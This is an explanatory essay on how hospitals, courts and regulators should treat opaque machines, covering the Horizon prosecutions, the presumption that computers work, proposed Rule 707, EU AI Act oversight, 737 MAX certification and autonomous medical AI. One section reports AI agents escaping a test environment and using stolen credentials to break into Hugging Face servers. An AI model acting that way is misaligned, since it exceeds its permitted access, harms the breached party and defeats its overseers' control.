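Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people who work with opaque AI in war or medicine should see themselves as its handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs. This would give them more real control over it. A dog's handler cannot see into its mind, but she knows from long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave. An AI's handler would gain similar familiarity by taking part in its training and trying to trick it into making mistakes. She would decide when to use it, answer for the results, and help engineers find out what went wrong.

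Wood argues mainly from military examples and offers the approach as a sketch. He acknowledges that the comparison with dogs is imperfect. Networked AI systems can repeat one mistake on many machines at once. Handlers can also grow too fond of a machine. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

The proposal has further problems in a hospital. A handler's instincts improve only if she finds out when she was wrong, and the triage nurse may have gone home before anyone diagnosed the heart attack. Familiarity can also make people less watchful, as it seems to have done for Parasuraman's participants. Unlike a dog, a program may change overnight when someone updates it. And a company that sells its program to 1,000 hospitals can't invite every nurse to help train it.

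A hospital could train a few handlers for each shift, show them past cases that the program got wrong, and tell them how their own patients fared. It would also have to let them overrule the program without penalty. It would then be fair to ask a handler to answer for how she used the program, but not for a fault the maker had hidden from her.

### Trust as a moral relationship

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) describe trust in AI as a moral relationship between people that the AI mediates. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They think it is a mistake to start, as regulators and companies usually do, by treating trustworthiness as a property to design into a system and certify. Instead, they want developers to work with communities for years, starting at the design stage, and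 to record whom they consulted and how they used what they heard. They also argue that people who have experienced discrimination or surveillance may have good reason to distrust a system that meets every formal standard.

For the triage program, this would mean consulting patients about the trade-off before the hospital bought it. Suppose a more cautious setting would find 40 more urgent patients a year but make 3,000 others wait an extra half hour. No test can show which setting is better, and the people in the waiting room have at least as much right to a say as the maker. But their agreement would not compensate the woman, and it would not show that the program works, because a hospital could consult everyone and the program could still miss twice as many patients as its maker promised.

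### What the woman can demand

The program owns nothing, so neither Ryan's theory nor Nguyen's gives the woman a reason to seek compensation from it. The dispute matters more for what the hospital may say to her. If people can only rely on a program, not trust it, then "we trusted the program" explains why the nurse accepted the ranking but does not excuse it. Somebody still has to show that the hospital had good reason to rely on the program for patients like her.

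The hospital should therefore be able to tell the patient why it used the program, what error rate it had accepted and what the nurse did with the ranking. It may be unable to say why the program ranked her so low, and any explanation the program generates may not be true. If patients are entitled to reasons for their own place in the queue, an opaque ranking should not be all that determines it. The nurse would have to make her own brief assessment, which she could explain afterwards.

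Someone who apologises accepts fault and promises to do better. The apology to the woman should therefore come from somebody with the authority to change how the hospital works, even though a chatbot could word it perfectly. If the program was unsuitable, that person is more likely to be a manager than the nurse.

Harmed patients can receive compensation before anyone proves fault. Suppose the hospital sees 50,000 patients a year, and 10 of the 100 urgent patients the program misses suffer lasting harm that costs an average of $250,000 each. Compensating all ten would cost $50 per patient seen. If the hospital had to pay the same when a nurse working alone missed someone, it would also have a financial reason to use whichever method harmed fewer people.

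An organisation that treats its machine as beyond question may punish the wrong people, as the British Post Office did when it prosecuted branch managers over false shortfalls reported by its faulty accounting software. If the triage program misses too many patients, the hospital should stop using it, without having to decide whether it deserves blame. If the hospital dismissed the nurse instead, the program would still rank the next woman with an aching jaw the same way. But if a manager knew the program was missing patients and concealed this, withdrawing the program is not enough, because the same manager could be in charge of its replacement.

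## How should courts treat what a machine reports?

The British Post Office could win convictions with figures from faulty software partly because courts in England and Wales presume that computers work. A court can't investigate every machine whose output is used as evidence, so the law needs a rule for when neither side proves anything about the machine. The rule can be to exclude the output until the party relying on it shows that the machine was working, or to admit it until the other party shows that it may not have been, and England and Wales have tried both.

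### From proof to presumption

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a party to use a computer-produced document as evidence only after showing that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked for views on changing the law, reprints these main conditions.

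This requirement was less demanding than it sounds. In 1993, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could testify that they had been working, even if she did not understand computers. Such a witness could rule out a visible breakdown but not a hidden software fault.

*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a Bentham's Gaze briefing note, describes how this presumption came about. As computer evidence became more common, prosecutors found the requirement burdensome. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that section 69 served "no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it in 1999, and from 2000 courts presumed that a computer had been working unless there was evidence to the contrary. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt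 that the computer was working.

The Law Commission recognised that a defendant who did not know how a machine worked might struggle to produce evidence of a fault. It predicted that courts would ask for very little evidence from someone who could not be expected to produce more, but this prediction proved wrong.

### The Horizon prosecutions

From 1999, the Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu ran. Self-employed sub-postmasters managed most branches and had to make good any shortfall. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. In one case, which came to light in 2015, a screen froze while a sub-postmaster was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash. She pressed the key four times, and the system recorded £8,000 each time. The accounts then showed £32,000, so £24,000 seemed to be missing. Fujitsu's staff could also alter branch accounts remotely,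 which the Post Office denied for years.

Published totals of the prosecutions differ, mainly because some include only the cases the Post Office brought itself. It prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015, and other prosecutors brought nearly 300 more cases. Most counts give more than 900 convictions, while the Ministry of Justice says only that there were hundreds. The figure of just over 70 quashed convictions in Bentham's Gaze dates from before 2024, when Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute.

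Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, asked for Horizon's records before her trial in 2010 but did not get what her expert needed. Days before the trial, the Post Office's lawyers received a note from Fujitsu about a bug that caused errors in branch accounts, but they did not tell her defence. A jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

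Other defendants did not know what to ask for. As Bentham's Gaze points out, someone who has never seen how a system fails can't tell which documents would reveal a failure. A software fault can look like normal operation, and even when people notice an error, they may be unable to tell whether the software or the user caused it. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, hoping to avoid a theft conviction and prison, so they never tested the presumption. Records of a system's faults are little use to such defendants unless they receive them before pleading.

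The faults became public through a civil case that 555 claimants brought against the Post Office. In December 2019, the judge found that errors in Horizon could have caused the apparent shortfalls. Few defendants could have paid for such a case. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, says in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a House of Lords transcript, that the Post Office spent more than £100 million on its defence.

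A computer that is almost always right can still be poor evidence of a crime. Suppose 10,000 branches submit accounts every week, or 520,000 sets a year, and the software creates a large false shortfall in one set out of 10,000. It is right 99.99% of the time but produces 52 false shortfalls a year. If 50 sub-postmasters a year really take that much money, slightly more than half of the large shortfalls are false. With no other evidence, a court that presumed the software was working because it nearly always works would convict more innocent people than thieves.

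### Was the presumption to blame?

Some lawyers think the main failure was in disclosure. English prosecutors already have a duty to hand over material that might help the defence, and if the Post Office had done so, many of the convictions would probably not have happened, whatever the law presumed about computers. This seems right about cases like Misra's. But the presumption makes the duty easier to neglect, because a prosecutor who may presume that a computer works has little reason to look for its faults.

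The older Capture cases also count against section 69. Some branches used Capture, a program that preceded Horizon, in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. Lord Beamish says that Capture was faulty too and that fewer than 30 convictions are disputed. The first to reach the Court of Appeal is that of a woman who has since died. The Post Office opposed the appeal, although an influential group told it that there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026). If those convictions were wrong, requiring prosecutors to show that the computer was working did not prevent them.

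### Attempts to change the law

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection, and to leave out evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs, reports of what is on a phone, and breathalyser readouts. Breathalyser readouts fit badly in the second group, because a breathalyser calculates alcohol concentration from a sensor's signal. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, responded that the law should take computer evidence more seriously than either section 69 or the presumption had.

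A year later, the government had not announced a decision, and peers tried to force one by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. Amendment 61, which Baroness Chakrabarti moved in February 2026, would have reinstated section 69. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law-reform charity, supported the amendment and argued that AI and deepfakes made it more important.

The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could be an "enormous obstacle" for defendants. But she objected, in a speech on Parallel Parliament, that computers now produce far more of the evidence than they did in 1984. She said section 69 might now cover text messages, emails, medical records, driving-licence records and even lists of previous convictions, and that requiring proof for all of these could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. Baroness Kidron noted, in another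 speech on the site, that ministers in the previous government and in Levitt's own had already warned of delays and extra work for prosecutors. Levitt saw a much better case for changing the rule where a conviction depends solely or mainly on computer evidence.

The objection about burden is strong against section 69, but weaker against a rule that applies only when somebody disputes the evidence. Suppose courts hear a million cases a year with computer evidence, and certifying the computers takes an hour a case. That is a million hours, nearly all spent on evidence that nobody doubts. If defendants instead challenge the computer in 1% of cases, and each challenge takes 40 hours, the total is 400,000 hours.

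In March, Chakrabarti returned with an amendment closer to the less burdensome design. Amendment 21 would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. In the debate, recorded on Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and pointed out that courts there still functioned. This is some evidence that courts can cope with stricter rules, but it doesn't show that the rules catch hidden faults.

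Arbuthnot had left a meeting with the impression that the minister wanted to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026*. The Act covers offenders' attendance at sentencing, the powers of the Victims' Commissioner and the costs that private prosecutors can recover, among other things, but it does not change the presumption.

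Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working. The rules were meant to promote compliance with conditions already in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, not to create new ones. One condition, in section 129, is that when a machine's statement depends on information from a person, somebody must prove that the information was accurate. The same section preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. Better compliance might therefore expose a clerk's typing error, but not a fault like the frozen screen, where the sub-postmaster had entered the right amount.

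The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, contained nothing on computer evidence. At its June meeting, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also common law, so removing it would probably take an Act of Parliament or a decision by a higher court.

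### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American reformers have concentrated on machines that do the work of an expert witness. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. If an expert uses an AI program, the judge can examine the program under this rule. But a technician might run a face-recognition program and present the match while knowing nothing about how the program works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to the technician, who offers no opinion of her own, and a lawyer can't cross-examine the program.

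The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, describes how it tried to close this gap with a draft of Rule 707, published in August 2025. Under the draft, a party offering "machine-generated" evidence without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The committee did not require anyone to explain each step of the machine's reasoning. Some commenters wanted an expert every time, while others argued that unbiased validation tests could show that a program was reliable. A computational reliabilist would side with the second group if the tests covered cases like the one before the court.

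The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", so that nobody would have to prove that a thermometer works. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that critics widely considered the exemption unnecessary and vague. Police treat the breathalyser as a routine instrument, but Massachusetts's alcohol-testing office withheld hundreds of records of failed calibrations. In 2023, the state's highest court barred prosecutors from using breath-test results from about 27,000 people. Ease of use is therefore a bad reason to exempt a device. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested that the rule should cover "computer-generated conclusions", which would exclude a stored email without a list of exempt instruments.

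The Justice Department had cast the only vote against publishing the draft rule and continued to object to it. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony. That could happen if judges read a rule about evidence offered without an expert as permission to leave the expert out.

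People also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. One witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that, as of January 2026, he could find no case in which a party had offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Both sides may be right, because generative AI is only one kind of AI and his search would have missed cases that ended in a guilty plea or an unpublished ruling.

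In May 2026, the committee revised the draft but recommended no action on it. Its report went to the Standing Committee, which reviews such proposals, for a meeting in early June. The new version applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence, drops the exemption for instruments and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though judges could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

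This version would make it harder to get a program's output admitted without scrutiny, but it is hard to apply to neural networks. An expert who has tested a face-recognition program on thousands of similar photographs can say how often it is wrong without being able to say why it matched two particular photographs. If judges read "explain how" as a demand for the program's reasons, they would exclude reliable evidence or encourage experts to invent an explanation. The expert should be able to satisfy the rule by explaining the tests.

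The narrower scope also leaves out ordinary software. The draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Horizon added up transactions, so it arguably did none of these, and a similar American system could fall outside the rule.

Any version of Rule 707 the committee adopts will take more than three years to come into force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee planned a conference in October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, rulemaking too slow for the technology, and how to define AI.

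### Who should pay to show that a machine worked?

One sensible principle is to place the burden of proof on whoever can most easily find out whether the machine was working properly. Fujitsu could have searched its own list of Horizon's faults in an afternoon, while a sub-postmaster had no way to reconstruct it. In a criminal trial, another reason to put the burden on the prosecution is that it already has to prove guilt. Presuming that the machine worked properly shifts part of that burden to the defendant if she can't realistically rebut the presumption.

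Bentham's Gaze proposes a two-stage procedure for challenging computer evidence. If a party has reasonable grounds to challenge evidence that matters to the case, the other side must first disclose records that a well-run system already has. These include known bugs and what was done about them, audit reports, security standards, and evidence that the operator controls changes to the software. If the records are inadequate, or reveal many bugs or a relevant one, a closer examination follows.

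The table compares how four rules would treat a text message that nobody disputes and a set of accounts that the defendant says is wrong.

| Rule | Undisputed text message | Disputed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69 | Prosecutor shows that the computer was working | Prosecutor shows that the computer was working, perhaps through an ordinary user |
| Presumption | Court admits it | Court admits them unless the defendant has evidence of a fault |
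| Amendment 21 | Court admits it | Court admits them if reasonably satisfied that they are reliable |
| Bentham's Gaze proposal | Court admits it | Prosecutor discloses error records, then faces closer examination if they reveal problems |

Error records can change what a jury should make of a single shortfall, because they can show that a pattern nobody in court would otherwise notice is a sign of a bug. Suppose the records describe a bug that enters the same payment several times, and half of the software's false shortfalls are exact multiples of a recent payment, compared with one in 100 shortfalls caused by theft. If a defendant's £24,000 shortfall is exactly three times a recent £8,000 payment, and error and theft seemed equally likely beforehand, a software error is now 50 times as likely as theft.

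They also prevent an operator from treating each complaint as if it were the first. The Post Office told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. A clean record proves little if the people who keep it dismiss reports of failure. A defendant who can see other users' complaints can at least check whether they resemble hers.

The proposal's weak point is its condition that a challenge must have reasonable grounds. If "I didn't take the money" is not enough, the sub-postmaster is no better off than before. Levitt's distinction could help. Where the prosecution's case depends solely or mainly on a computer, the rules could require the prosecutor to disclose the error records before the defendant pleads, without waiting for a challenge. Routine evidence would still be admitted unopposed, so the courts would avoid most of the extra work that ministers fear.

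Courts need somewhat different records for an AI system, because a neural network may have no list of bugs that explains its mistakes. A defendant whom a face-recognition program has identified needs to know which version the police used, what photographs they gave it, what other matches it returned and how often it is wrong on pictures of similar quality. Her expert should also be able to run the same version. The police may not have this information if they rent the program from a company that treats it as a trade secret or replaces old versions without keeping them. They can require in the contract that the company keep and disclose this information. If they don't, the prosecution should bear the consequences, because the defendant had no say in which program the police chose.

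## How should institutions decide what a machine may do without human approval?

Courts judge a machine's output after someone has relied on it, but hospitals, airlines and government agencies have to decide beforehand what a machine may do without human approval. The most common rule is to keep a person in charge who can review and overrule the machine's decisions. This works only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong, and experiments on automation bias and complacency suggest that people often can't.

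### A person in charge

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help diagnose patients. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an annotated text of the rule, lists what the maker must enable supervisors to do: understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

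Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it does not require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Countries can waive this requirement for policing and border control. Working in pairs did not help the students in Skitka's study, but those pairs did not make the separate checks that the Act requires.

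Knowing about a bias may not reduce it much, since explaining the errors beforehand only partly helped the same students. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law concentrates on makers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A maker can warn about the bias in the manual, but it can't give a nurse more than 90 seconds for each patient. A separate article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Inspectors will still struggle to test any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is "effective", or when a supervisor understands a system well enough.

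These duties do not apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 amendments, systems used in fields such as employment, education and migration must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products already covered by safety law, including medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also weakened a duty that bears on oversight by requiring organisations only to support their staff in learning about AI, rather than take measures to ensure that they know enough about it.

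### Can oversight make things worse?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He reviewed 41 policies and found that most of the evidence suggests they cannot. He thinks the policies can then do harm in two ways. They legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. They also let the agency and the company that sold the algorithm blame that official for failing to prevent any harm it causes.

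In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Crash investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive, and that the car's original emergency braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. The driver was at fault, but Uber had asked her to watch a machine that nearly always worked, which most people do badly.

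Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. Agencies would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then review and reject the plan.

People do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had given staff the wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff also had information that did not depend on the score, including what the caller told them, and they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. The result suggests that oversight works better when the supervisor has information the machine doesn't, which is seldom true of a developer approving a long series of commands.

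Defenders of human oversight can also say that it does more than catch errors. A man who has lost his benefits may want to explain his circumstances to someone who can change the decision, though a right of appeal would let him do so without an official having to approve every decision in advance. A third reply is that Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee effectively, so a system whose supervisors catch nothing would arguably break the law. This reply is persuasive only if somebody measures what the supervisors catch. Green makes a strong case against using a supervisor as a substitute for evidence about the machine, but a much weaker one against having both.

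### How aviation decides what evidence to ask for

Aviation regulators begin with the harm a failure could do, which ranges from boredom if the seat-back screens stop working to the death of everyone aboard if the flight controls do. The table gives the usual limits for large airliners and the number of objectives that software must meet under DO-178C, the industry's main standard.

| Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable frequency, per flight hour | Software objectives |
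|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: the aircraft may be lost | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| Major: much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| Minor: slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| None | No limit | 0 |

Nobody can test software for billions of hours, so the objectives mostly concern how engineers write and check it. For example, engineers must trace the code to written requirements. For the most critical software, people who did not write it must verify that 30 of the 71 objectives are met. A neural network fits this scheme badly because nobody can trace its weights to requirements in the same way.

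American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. This was partly because of better training and lessons from earlier crashes, but critical software also seldom caused serious problems.

The scheme depends on judging correctly how bad a failure could be. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise it and correct it within seconds. That classification allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rules would not have allowed one faulty part to cause it.

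American crash investigators found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted nose-down movement, but not to the alarms that a broken sensor would set off at the same time. In both crashes, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down again and again while the crew dealt with several warnings.

Regulators and pilots also lacked information they needed. During development, Boeing let MCAS act at low speeds and move the tail about four times as far as first planned. The group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided what pilots should learn did not know about the low-speed change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most crews had never heard of it. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

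After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It told airlines to remind pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing changed the MCAS software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA had the evidence but had not decided in advance how much risk would justify grounding the aircraft. When the 737 MAX returned in late 2020, MCAS compared two sensors and could act only once each time it was triggered, and pilots had to train for it in a simulator.

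Other safety rules also let makers influence how strictly regulators treat a product. Under the amended AI Act, whether an AI system counts as a "safety component" depends on the purpose its maker intends. A part intended only for convenience or efficiency does not count. This exclusion is sensible for a program that tidies up a dashboard, but a system can endanger people even if it was first intended for something other than safety. MCAS, for example, began as a way to make the new plane handle like the old one.

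### What medical AI may do alone

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised well over 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Most reached the market because their makers showed that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. This often requires tests on stored images but no trial with patients. In Europe, independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices, and the AI Act will add its own duties from 2028. The industry wanted a single set of rules under device law but did not get it, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026). However, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the European Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, so the duties may change again before they apply.

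Updates complicate any system of authorisation, because a new version may behave differently from the one the regulator examined. The FDA lets a maker submit a plan that describes future changes, how the maker will test each one and what results would be good enough. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act similarly requires no new assessment for changes that the maker specified at the first one. This is reasonable for retraining a program on images from a new scanner, as long as the maker must test each version against a fixed standard. A hospital should still ask which version it is running, since its own experience may be with an older one.

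Most of these devices advise a clinician, but a few are allowed to act without one. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Its result shows a family doctor's staff whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Its maker first tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics, against thresholds agreed with the FDA beforehand. It detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease, where at least 85% was required, and cleared 90.7% of the others, where at least 82.5% was required. The program does one narrow task, a specialist sees the patients it refers, and the others return for another test in a year.

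In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which a program from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the program acted alone. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%. An error rate just under that limit may be acceptable for a skin cream, but not for a drug that could kill someone whose kidneys have begun to fail.

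### When the maker holds the evidence

Boeing knew more about MCAS than the people who approved the training for it, and AI companies similarly hold most of the evidence about their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Representative Casar's office complained that the company had not released the logs he requested. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI might have limited the independent audit and that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged.

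On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the week before. The company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but did not give more specific reasons.

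The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that company policies on the investigation "were being developed in real time" and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked for that access to be removed, accidentally opened a sensitive message while she still had it, and reported this within minutes.

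Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has good reasons to restrict sensitive information, and an employee can break a rule in good faith when the rule is unclear. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who don't know what they are allowed to share may tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing rules on what its staff may tell an evaluator, as the three researchers asked.

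In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want this access. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model shortly before its release, which was too late to catch the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. The argument is sound, although Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it offers this kind of work.

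The four organisations assessing OpenAI have less access than its employees do. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

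The arrangements for outside assessors to work with OpenAI are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research is allowed to publish the conditions and limits of its work, which helps readers see what a favourable report does not cover. But unlike an aviation regulator, which can ground an aircraft, these assessors can only publish what they find.

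### A program that clears normal chest X-rays

Suppose a hospital is considering a program that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and leaves the rest to radiologists. One such program, ChestLink, has been on sale in Europe since 2022, when the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained approval for it. National rules may still require a clinician to take responsibility for each image.

The hospital can learn from a 2023 Danish study in which Louis Plesner and colleagues ran ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients. Expert radiologists judged 1,100 of these abnormal and 429 normal. The program would have cleared 120 of the normal X-rays and 10 of the abnormal ones, one of which showed a critical problem. The original radiologists' reports had missed about 6% of the critical cases, while the program would have missed one in 617. It would have missed so few because it would have sent even most normal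 X-rays, 72% of them, to a radiologist. This adds little work for the hospital, because radiologists would have read those X-rays anyway.

The hospital should check how often the program clears an X-ray with a serious problem that a radiologist would have caught, since it's possible that nobody else will look at the X-rays it clears. Of 130 cleared X-rays, 10 (about 8%) were abnormal, but some of the abnormalities may have been harmless, and radiologists might have missed some of them too.

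The hospital could begin by letting the program clear X-rays only for adults whom family doctors have referred for a standard front-view image on one of its two newer scanners. A radiologist would read all other X-rays, including those of anyone coughing up blood, because a normal image does not rule out cancer. There is good reason for these limits, since a machine's accuracy can differ greatly between groups of cases. The software should enforce them so that staff don't have to remember them.

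**Evidence beforehand.** Suppose a radiologist spends a minute and a half on a normal X-ray, worth $5, and each serious miss the program adds costs $100,000 on average. By the delegation rule, the program is worth using only if it adds fewer than one serious miss per 20,000 X-rays cleared. By the rule of three, it would have to clear 60,000 without adding one to show this. If the hospital takes 50,000 suitable X-rays a year and the program clears 8.5% of them, as in Denmark, it would clear about 4,250 a year and the test would take about 14 years.

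The hospital can get most of the cases it needs from its archive. The program would clear about 42,500 of the X-rays stored over ten years, and the original reports and later diagnoses would show which serious problems radiologists had caught. If the program added no misses, the upper bound on its rate of added misses would be about one in 14,000. Other hospitals could supply the remaining cases. The maker should not be the only one to run this test, for the same reason that OpenAI should not be the only one to examine its agents.

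The hospital should withdraw the human readers gradually, because no one can tell from the archive whether the program works with this year's patients and scanners.

| Stage | Who reads the X-rays the program would clear | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Radiologists, without seeing the program's verdict | After about 3,000 with no added serious miss (eight or nine months) |
| Delayed check | A radiologist, the day after the patient gets the result | After about 1,000 more (three months) |
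| Sampled check | A radiologist reads one in ten, chosen at random | When something triggers a pause |

The silent trial adds almost no work, because radiologists have to read those X-rays anyway. Testing in stages is normal for new drugs, but the details for medical AI are still proposals, and nobody seems to have compared hospitals that release a program in stages with hospitals that don't.

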